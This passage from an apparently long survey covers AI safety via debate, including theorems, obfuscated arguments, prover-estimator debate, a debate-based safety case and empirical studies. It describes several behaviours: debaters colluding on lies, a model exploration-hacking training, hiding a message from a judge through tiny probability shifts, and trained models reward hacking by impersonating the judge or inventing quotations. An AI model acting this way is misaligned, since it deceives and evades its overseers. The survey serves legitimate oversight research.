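The theorems about honest debaters winning don't apply if both are dishonest. If Alice and Bob agree on the same false total, the judge never sees a dispute. With h above 1/2 this isn't an equilibrium, because either of them would win more often by switching to honesty. It can become one if the game is no longer zero-sum. Suppose each debater also receives a bonus c whenever the judge accepts a falsehood. If both lie, each expects 1/2 + c, while switching to honesty brings h + (1 − h) · c. Lying together is therefore stable when

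c ≥ 1 − 1/(2h).

With h = 0.6, a bonus worth one sixth of a win is enough. With h = 1, it takes half a win.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where two AIs know the truth and the human takes their evidence at face value. Both AIs argue for whichever answer is easier to support, true or false, even if they slightly prefer the human to believe the other one. This result reverses with three debaters, because the side with more advocates wins regardless of which answer is easier to support.

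Training may also cycle, as it can with a solver and an auditor. Irving and colleagues point out that two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies because they never see any.

Debate assumes that an honest debater can find and explain the flaw in a false argument, which fails if Alice is much stronger than Bob. If she wins 99% of debates whether or not she lies, her rewards give her no reason to be honest. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice's extra computing power doesn't matter as long as Bob can run the whole procedure and predict people's judgments accurately. Irving and colleagues suggest keeping the debaters equally strong by using the same model for both. This doesn't help if constructing a false argument is so much easier than finding its flaw that neither copy could refute the other.

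## When does an honest debater lose, and can the rules be repaired?

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem in experiments where people debated physics questions before judges who knew less physics. The team closed several loopholes, such as evasive answers and words that changed their meaning halfway through. But a dishonest debater could still often construct an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument with so many plausible steps that nobody involved could find the flawed one, even though both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong.

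Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. Alice argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false. If he could always tell which, he could factor the number, and much of the world's encryption relies on factoring such numbers being too hard.

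Barnes and Christiano also give a way to defend any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, as far as anyone can tell. She then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two statements is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. To defend either one, call it S, she picks a new uncertain statement B. She argues that B implies S, and that if B implies S, then S is true. This splits a true S into two true statements, and a false S into one true and one false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which.

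### A thousand steps that all look sound

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. As far as Bob can tell, each step is 99.9% likely to be sound. If the judge checks 100 steps at random, there is a 90% chance of missing the false one.

Suppose that half of the 1,000-step arguments that reach the judge are sound and half contain one hidden flaw. If the judge checks 100 steps and finds no flaw, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to only 52.6%. Reaching 99% takes about 990 checks, nearly the whole argument.

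The judge could rule that Alice loses whenever Bob insists that her argument has a flaw, even if he can't find it. But a dishonest Bob can say this about any long argument. If Alice's 1,000 steps are all sound, he can claim that each is 99.9% likely to be correct and that there is probably a mistake among them. Every step the judge checks turns out to be sound, which is almost exactly what Bob predicted. Under this rule, the judge would reject long honest arguments along with obfuscated ones. If Bob must instead find the flaw, the judge would accept both.

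Long honest arguments came up in the physics debates. Barnes and Christiano show two in which the debaters had written out less than half of the argument and already had about 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any of these claims was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

Sometimes an honest Alice can explain why Bob should have found a flaw if one existed. A mathematician can point out that the proof behind a primality test is short and well understood, while factoring is known to be hard. A physicist who trusts an approach because similar ones have worked on many earlier problems cannot give the judge such an explanation. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate is trustworthy only for arguments where a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws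 to make the conclusion false.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### An estimator instead of a critic

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice is the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*, and they play as follows:

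1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. For example, he can say that each of four is 75% likely to be true and that exactly one is false.
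4. Alice picks one subclaim. The players repeat steps 2 to 4 with Bob's probability for it, until they have made an agreed number of splits, d.
5. Alice says whether Bob's last probability is too high or too low, and a person judges the one small claim that remains.

The payments depend on a number ρ (rho), which limits how delicate Alice's argument may be. Let r = 1/ρ. At the start, Alice earns r^(d+1) multiplied by the probability that Bob gave to her answer. At a split with k splits left, counting that one, she earns on average

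r^k · s · (c − p).

Here p is the probability Bob gave the claim earlier, and c is the probability that follows from his new figures for its subclaims. The number s is +1 if Alice said that p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she said it was about right. When the person judges the last claim, Alice earns s · (v − p) and Bob loses the same amount, where v is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

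Suppose Alice says that a medicine works, and everyone agrees that it does if at least three of its four trials are sound. A trial is sound if at least three of its four records are in order. There are two splits, and ρ is 2, so the stakes are 1/8 at the start, 1/4 at the first split, 1/2 at the second and 1 before the judge. In fact, all four trials are sound and all 16 records are in order.

If Bob is honest, he says 100% throughout, and Alice earns 1/8, or 0.125. If he says at the start that the medicine has only a 20% chance of working, she earns 0.025 at that point, so he has saved 0.1. He now has to make his other figures fit. An 80% chance of failure requires an 80% chance that at least two trials are unsound, which he can spread evenly by giving each trial 60%. For the trial that Alice picks, he can spread the error again by giving each record 80%. Alice says "too low" every time:

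| When Bob's figures return to the truth | His last false figure | What Alice then earns |
|---|---|---|
| At the first split | 20% | 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2 |
| At the second split | 60% | 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| When a person judges the record | 80% | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |

The lie costs Bob 0.2 wherever it ends, twice what he saved. Each split lets him halve his error, but the stakes double.

Now suppose the medicine doesn't work, and Alice uses an obfuscated argument to claim that it does. Her argument requires all four trials to be sound, and a trial is sound only if all four of its records are in order. One record is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the medicine a 0% chance of working. He gives each trial a 75% chance of being sound, and says that exactly one is unsound. For the trial that Alice picks, he gives each record a 93.75% chance, or 15/16, of being in order. These figures are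 consistent, so Alice earns nothing at the start or at either split. If she tells the judge that Bob's figure for a record is too low, she gains 1/16 in 15 cases out of 16 and loses 15/16 in the other, for an average of zero. She would have earned 0.125 by admitting that the medicine doesn't work.

### The theorem and Bob's computing budget

Three new co-authors found and corrected an error in how the first version of the main theorem defined stability. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version, which covers questions where a correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that people could check in a reasonable number of steps. The theorem mainly assumes that, when the answer is true, Alice can answer every subclaim that could come up and her argument is *ρ-stable*. This means that if each subclaim has at most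 a small probability ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ · ε of being wrong.

An honest Alice who meets these conditions earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computing Bob has. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice needs neither condition. For any strategy she uses, Bob has a reply that holds her average payoff to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

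where η is a margin that he can shrink by using more computing. If Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply, she therefore does best by answering nearly all questions correctly. If the two conditions hold for all but a small enough share of questions, she gives wrong answers to less than 5ε of them, where ε is now the accuracy the developer chooses.

This is an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge will detect a particular lie. Economists call this arrangement, where one player commits and the other responds, a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest imitating it in training by updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

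Bob's computing is described as comparable to Alice's, but the bound in the theorem is generous. His strategy is a circuit whose size is at most proportional to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where q is the number of subclaims per split and n is the length of the question. Each gate in the circuit may call on Alice's own abilities. With four subclaims, two splits, ρ = 2 and ε = 1%, the margin η is 0.00125. Leaving out the constant factor, the formula then allows Bob about 42 billion gates for every bit of the question. A practical Bob may need far less, but the factor 2^(3q) explains why Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

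### Arguments that fail if one step fails

Stability is the same as limited sensitivity in Li and colleagues' sampling protocol, so an argument is stable if it rests on a clear majority of papers but not if it rests on a bare majority.

A security review is a natural example of an unstable argument. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and is secure only if none of them lets an attacker in. If all 1,000 are safe, ρ is 1,000. A dishonest Bob can claim that the program is certainly insecure while giving each function a 99.9% chance of being safe, so each of those estimates is off by only 0.1 percentage points. Most mathematical proofs have the same weakness, because they depend on every step.

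If the medicine in the earlier example works, but the argument now needs all four trials and all four records in each, then the argument's ρ is 4 while the stakes are still set for a ρ of 2. Bob lies by giving the medicine 0%, each trial 75% and each record 93.75%. Alice answers truthfully throughout and earns only 1/16, half of what she would earn against an honest Bob, so Bob gains by lying.

The overseer could set ρ to 4, which makes honesty Bob's best reply again. But an honest Alice would then earn only 1/64 against an honest Bob, and it takes many more debates to distinguish so small a reward from zero. If an argument splits in two ten times, and both halves must be true each time, her guaranteed reward is 1/2,048, which is no better than looking for the flaw at random.

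Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe. If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol may reject a true conclusion, but it gives her no reason to defend a false one. The overseer can detect this because Alice's average payoff falls below what an honest, stable argument would earn.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. An overseer could always have avoided false conclusions by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a way to keep long honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones, but the protocol still rejects the honest ones too. Her objection seems right for the security review, where "no answer" doesn't much help someone decide whether to release the program. The protocol is more useful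 where evidence overlaps. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of code review, Alice has to supply enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts each test.

A different protocol is unlikely to remove this limit without using some further fact about human judgment. Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol handles exactly the same stable arguments, but it protects the judge on every question instead of on average, and it makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Their lower bound on the number of human judgments applies to any protocol that treats people as an oracle, so new rules can't let a judge verify an argument with 1,000 indispensable and unrelated steps using only a few human judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for claims that rest on overlapping evidence.

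### From an equilibrium to a trained model

A *safety case* gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent with prover-estimator debate. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques, and most of the gaps lie between the theorem and the trained model.

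First, training has to find the equilibrium. The theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists by describing how to build him through repeated small corrections. Each correction requires knowing the true answers, so nobody can run this procedure on the questions that matter. Ordinary training would have to reach a similar Bob by trial and error, and there is no proof that it will. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train language models on the full prover-estimator game, and in their subtitle they describe the work as a study of "incentive misalignment".

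A model could also prevent training from reaching the equilibrium. In *exploration hacking*, a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces it. If Bob never tries a certain counterargument, Alice's false claims may keep winning, and the rewards will level off just as they would at a real equilibrium. A developer could test for this by holding Alice fixed and training Bob further. If Alice's reward then drops sharply, the earlier training had missed a better strategy for Bob. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but say nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

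The human judgments at the end of each debate must also be good. Random mistakes should average out during training, but if people consistently believe a certain kind of false claim, training will teach Alice to make such claims. In mathematics, researchers can compare people's verdicts with the right answers, though the results may not carry over to research plans. To save money, a developer would probably train another model to imitate the human judges, and would have to show that its verdicts accurately reflect theirs.

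Accurate judgments on small claims may not add up to an accurate conclusion. Alice could use "safe" to mean one thing in one subclaim and something else in another, and a person who judges only one of them won't notice. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which catches this kind of inconsistency. Some true conclusions may also be impossible to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's judgment about which experiment is worth running.

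Even if all of this works, the agent still makes mistakes in a small share of cases, and Buhl and colleagues assume that it would choose the most damaging mistakes. If it takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 1% are bad, it can take about ten bad actions, so the developer must show that successful sabotage requires clearly more than ten. In their design, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, the developer resets everything after a run of about 12 hours, and the debates and training continue while the agent is in use. The argument fails for any task where one bad action could cause a disaster.

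### True statements chosen for a purpose

The safety case defines honesty as giving correct answers, but an AI can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It has 40 serious defects, each enough to prove her point, and ten of them come from neglected maintenance. If she picked a defect at random, she would mention maintenance a quarter of the time, but if she wants the judge to blame the maintenance crew, she can pick one of those ten every time while saying only true things and leading the judge to the correct verdict on the bridge.

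The bridge comes from Holland and colleagues, who model the problem by giving Alice two objectives. Her *task objective* is to win the debate. Her *latent objective* is some other effect on the judge, and she maximises

(chance of winning) + λ · (latent effect),

where λ is how much the second objective matters to her, while keeping her chance of winning above an acceptable level. In their main case, the latent effect is how many bits of information the transcript reveals about a hidden yes-or-no fact that has nothing to do with the verdict.

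In doubly-efficient debate, Alice states a probability for each step, and a random draw based on it decides the result. She can pass on a hidden fact by adding a small amount to every probability if the fact is true and subtracting the same amount if it is false. For the most stable procedures (K = 1), a shift of just under 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, is too small for an honest Bob to challenge reliably. Holland and colleagues prove that her chance of winning then stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the procedure answers yes. The information she passes on grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift, until it levels off.

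A shift of this size can convey the message only in a very long debate. Over 5.76 million steps, each with a true probability of 50%, the shift adds or removes about 2,400 "yes" results, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 1,200. Someone who knew the true probabilities could read the hidden fact from the total with about 98% accuracy. In a debate of a few hundred steps, the shift would reveal almost nothing. Choosing which defect to mention takes only one step, so it is probably the greater danger in practice.

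Holland and colleagues' remedy lets Bob challenge the average of Alice's last W probabilities as well as any single one. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of debates in which her claim is true, while one who shifts every probability by 1/(150 · √W) or more wins less than 1%. Setting W to 256 catches shifts of 1/2,400. Setting it to 25,600 catches shifts a tenth as large, so Alice would need 100 times as many steps to pass on the same message, but the judge has more to check. Alice might get around the test by alternating the direction of her shifts in a pattern that the intended reader knows, so that the shifts average out.

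No such test applies to the choice of defects, because there is no correct probability to compare it with. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a debate about whether a research paper contains untrue claims may miss a misleading selection of true ones. They propose debating each action the agent takes while preparing the paper, which would catch some misleading choices but not a series of steps that each look innocent. Holland and colleagues mention that an overseer could also shorten the debate or show the judge less of it, but say that each option needs its own analysis of how it would affect the verdicts and the information Alice passes on.

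## What have experiments with debate shown?

The debate theorems assume ideal players, so only experiments can show how debate works with real models and people. Some experiments measure whether a debate transcript helps a fixed judge. Others measure whether training on debates makes the maker's own answers more accurate. Hardly any measure whether debate makes checking easier, which is the main reason to want it when a full check takes a lot of work. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the others. For example, a critic that exaggerates every flaw can mislead the judge about correct answers and still push the maker towards fewer mistakes.

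Early studies mostly concerned the judge. In 2023 and 2024, teams led by Julian Michael and Akbir Khan asked questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and debaters could show the judge certified quotations, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Michael. Judges answered more accurately with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Khan's team also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton added tasks such as maths and coding, where nothing was hidden from the judge, and found smaller and less consistent gains. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training the debaters, again on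 questions about hidden stories.

### What a fair comparison has to measure

A judge's accuracy depends partly on how honest the AI is during the test. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school maths questions, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time. The trusting judge would therefore be over 90% accurate, even though the AI would face no penalty for lying. Consultancy, by contrast, is too weak a baseline for debate. In half the cases its judge hears only the wrong side, so a debate judge, who always hears both, will naturally do better.

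Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much more the AI earns by arguing for the truth. Their *agent score difference* is

ln p_T − ln p_F,

where p_T is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and p_F is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for that one instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29. They come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. A very persuasive adviser might reach 0.9 with either answer. The judge would then do well whenever the adviser chose to be honest, but the adviser would have no incentive to be.

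They tried this on 100 school maths questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using a version of the measure that runs from −2 to 2:

| What the judge had | Advantage of arguing for the truth |
|---|---|
| No help | 1.24 |
| One argument, with no reply | 1.23 |
| A conversation with one adviser | 0.28–0.37 |
| A debate | 1.37–1.42 |

The judge seems to have been much easier to mislead when it could question the adviser. Debate was the best protocol, but it was only a little better than no help, probably because the judge could solve most of the problems itself. The debaters lied only because their prompts told them to, so the test can't show what lies they would learn in training. The measure also leaves out how long the judge takes, so a protocol that gives the truth a slightly larger advantage could still be a poor choice if each verdict takes ten times as long.

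### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a weaker model read the whole problem and a proposed solution, then judge whether the solution was correct. A strong model wrote the solution, and the same model then acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with it. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. In the baseline, the solver defended its own solution without a critic, so no model had to argue for an answer it considered wrong.

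They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself:

| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge did its own checking: no critic → critic |
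|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In training, this would reduce the opportunities for reward hacking. Replacing the critic with a second adviser did not produce the same gain on the programming problems, so the extra computing alone doesn't explain the gain. Its size is less certain, because the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt.

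Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it recognises wrong solutions better than the unaided judge does, and if the judge tests the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. But the three successful pairings also used the most capable models, so with only five pairings it is hard to separate these conditions from general ability. After adding maths problems in June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal described the pattern more simply in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, saying that the judge has to be above some threshold of ability.

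Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings, so an overseer who wants a single verdict can skip them. The judges that benefited were also the ones that kept doing their own checking, so debate made their verdicts more accurate but didn't save them that work.

### People and AI models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people in five groups for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Only some of the participants judged debates on their own. The debates covered 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from the pair in three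 turns of at most 100 words.

People who judged a debate on their own were right 41.3% of the time before it and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant improvement. People who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates on their own, and with so few, 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin toss. The debate group also started below 50%, which left it more room to improve. The results are therefore stronger evidence that debate moved people towards the right answer than that it made them reliable.

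Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by how confident they were, raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. Confident verdicts were also more likely to be right. Among people who judged debates alone or before a group discussion, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could therefore send the uncertain cases for a full check.

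The AI judges' results were more mixed than the title suggests. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also told judges to start from a general belief about each technology, which was true in half the cases and false in the rest. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but three other models barely changed.

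Panels of AI judges suffered from shared errors, as peer prediction does. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, and judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. In seven-judge panels that mixed several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different assigned personas, so the improvement may not come entirely from using different models.

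### Training the maker with a critic

The most informative test so far of debate as a training method is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). It used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the rewards, to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

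Kenton and colleagues compared three formats. In the simplest, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In the second, Bob critiques the solution before the judge decides. In the third, Alice also gets a rebuttal. The judge votes eight times, and if six votes favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. One model learns both roles. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure results, except in a comparison run where they trained the model directly on the key.

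The judge's reliability was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the answer key and about 0 if they are unrelated to it. When Alice gave only one speech, the coefficient fell steadily during training. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way, nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

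With Bob's critiques, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. She still took mathematical shortcuts, but did not show the same hacking late in training. Her peak accuracy on problems held out from training was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for one speech and 77.3% for training on the answer key. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between one speech and the answer key, though this is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so when to stop training.

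Some of that durability may come from slower learning. For stability, the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Slower learning could delay hacking even if the critic had no effect, but it wouldn't easily explain the higher peak.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words:

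| Format | Original judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
| One speech | Reliability falls steadily | Least reliable, and Alice hacks it fastest |
| Speech and reply | Reliable for much longer | Better than one speech, but much less reliable than the original judge |
| Speech, reply and rebuttal | No advantage over a reply alone in early tests | Most reliable of the three, with accuracy close to that of the original judge with a reply |

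A rebuttal is therefore worth including when the judge can't work out the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues may have seen no benefit from rebuttals because their successful judges did their own checking. Their debaters also hadn't been trained to exploit the judge, and a rebuttal has more to correct once a critic has learned to bluff.

### A critic that learns to exaggerate

Bob learned to hack the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their blog post about the experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy collapsed in those runs. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse, but a limit can also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, by the end of training he rarely admitted that a solution was correct,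 although one version of his prompt told him to. Against the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob, because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Their goal is more modest than that of the theorems, where honesty is the best strategy for a debater in either role. Accepting dishonesty is also risky, because if the judge believes every accusation, Alice gets no more reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one.

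The judge may be the main obstacle to training a more honest critic. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob on fixed solutions, and he learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for leading the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly.

The rewards also affected Alice more than instructions did. When Kenton and colleagues told her to give wrong answers, she started out much less accurate but reached a similar peak after training. However, an instruction is easy to unlearn, and a model that acquired a dishonest goal in earlier training might be harder to correct.

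Other training experiments have had different results. Kenton and colleagues discuss one from the same year in which the maker's accuracy also rose, but hacking became worse as the critic learned to make spurious objections. They point out that the model could already solve most of the easier problems, and they think this is why the researchers weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. They also cite a study that picked the best of many sampled answers and critiques instead of training, in which adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic helped little. In Kenton and colleagues' own early tests, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. It is still unclear how much of the benefit depends on training both sides.

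### As the maker pulls further ahead

In all these experiments, the gap in ability between maker and judge was fairly small or hard to measure. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as it widens. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the opponent's rating in a game is D points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

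1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

which is 1 in 11 when D is 400. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, and then rated the models separately as overseers and as opponents in four games.

In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models made better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. That is encouraging, although on another set of questions greater ability made little difference to judges or debaters. In a game about hiding backdoors in code, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Those working backdoors were no harder to detect.

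Engels and colleagues also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. Every link has to hold, so three links that each work 90% of the time succeed together only 73% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they calculated these success rates with the best number of links:

| Game | Success rate | Success rate of a random overseer |
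|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Mafia (finding the hidden killer among the players) | 13.5% | Near zero |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% | Near zero |
| Stopping a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% | Near zero |

Debate appears to be the safest of the four games, but its judge does hardly better than chance. The rates in all four generally fall as the gap grows. They are extrapolated from straight lines fitted to models from 2025 and earlier, with opponents that deceived only because they were prompted to. The calculation also treats the links as independent, so it doesn't account for errors that one model passes on to the next.

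### Answers that were withheld

The results differ partly because the judges lacked different things. In the story experiments, the judge lacked information that a single quotation could supply. In maths and coding, the judge had all the information but might lack the ability to use it, so it had to follow the critic's argument or redo the work. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate had little to add for their AI judges because the models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, whereas most people did not know them. If so, comparing people with models partly meant comparing judges who needed the information with judges who already had it.

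| Experiments | What the judge lacked | Debaters | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story experiments, 2023–24 | The text | Mostly prompted | Reading a story |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Ability, and sometimes a calculator | Prompted | Answer key |
| Elasky and colleagues | Ability | Prompted | Hidden tests or solution grid |
| Kenton and colleagues | Ability | Trained | Answer key |
| Carro and colleagues | Specialist knowledge | Prompted | Looking up published facts |

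In every case the researchers could do the full check but withheld it from the judge, because otherwise they couldn't have measured the judge's mistakes. Guan and Hou likewise trained the prover-estimator game on tasks with verifiable answers. But a question with an answer key may be easier to debate than a research plan, because an objection to a calculation is either right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to recognise persuasive but unsound arguments when no objective answer exists.

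The story experiments come closest to testing whether debate saves the judge effort. Reading 8,000 words takes about half an hour, while a judge can read a short debate in a few minutes. The format of the maths experiment made it harder to save effort, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. Even after Bob exposed a flaw in her reasoning, the judge might have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer was wrong. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge would check only the disputed step.

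Researchers could test whether debate saves effort by giving two groups of experts the same number of hours and a set of claims that each take days to check. One group would judge debates about the claims, and the other would fully check a random sample. A separate team would have to check every claim in full to score both groups. Checking 100 claims at three days each would take 300 days of expert work, which helps explain why researchers have preferred problems with known answers.

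## Can a model be trained to give answers that are cheap to check?

Debate adds a critic, but the answer may still be hard to follow. A developer could instead train the maker to write answers that a weak checker can judge alone. Anil, Zhang and colleagues proposed a game for this in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). The maker (the prover) sends the checker (the verifier) one message about each claim. The prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts the claim, whether or not it is true, and the verifier is rewarded for judging the claim correctly.

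### Why the verifier has to commit first

Let v be the probability that the verifier assigns to a claim after reading the message. The prover's loss is always −ln v. The verifier's loss is −ln v if the claim is true and −ln(1 − v) if it is false. The players therefore have the same interests when the claim is true and opposite interests when it is false.

Anil and colleagues use a tiny example to show that the result depends on who chooses a strategy first. The prover sees a digit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and always claims that it is 1. It can send the message "one" only if the digit is 1 and "zero" only if the digit is 0, but it can send a blank at any time. "One" works like a valid proof, which nobody can write for a false claim. The verifier sees only the message. If v must stay between 1% and 99%, the losses are:

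| Who commits first | Prover's messages | Verifier's v | Prover's average loss | Verifier's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | "One" if the digit is 1, otherwise a blank | 99% after "one", 1% after anything else | 2.31 | 0.01 |
| Prover | Always a blank | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the verifier commits first, the prover does best by proving every claim it can. But a prover that commits first has to allow for the verifier adapting to its messages. If it proved the true claims, a blank would reveal that the digit was 0, and its loss on each false claim would be 4.61. It does better by never sending any information. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of putting out so much noise that people can't tell what is true.

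The verifier must also choose its strategy before it sees the claim. Otherwise its best strategy is to give the right verdict on that claim without checking anything. If the players choose at the same time, a valid proof system is an equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores every message.

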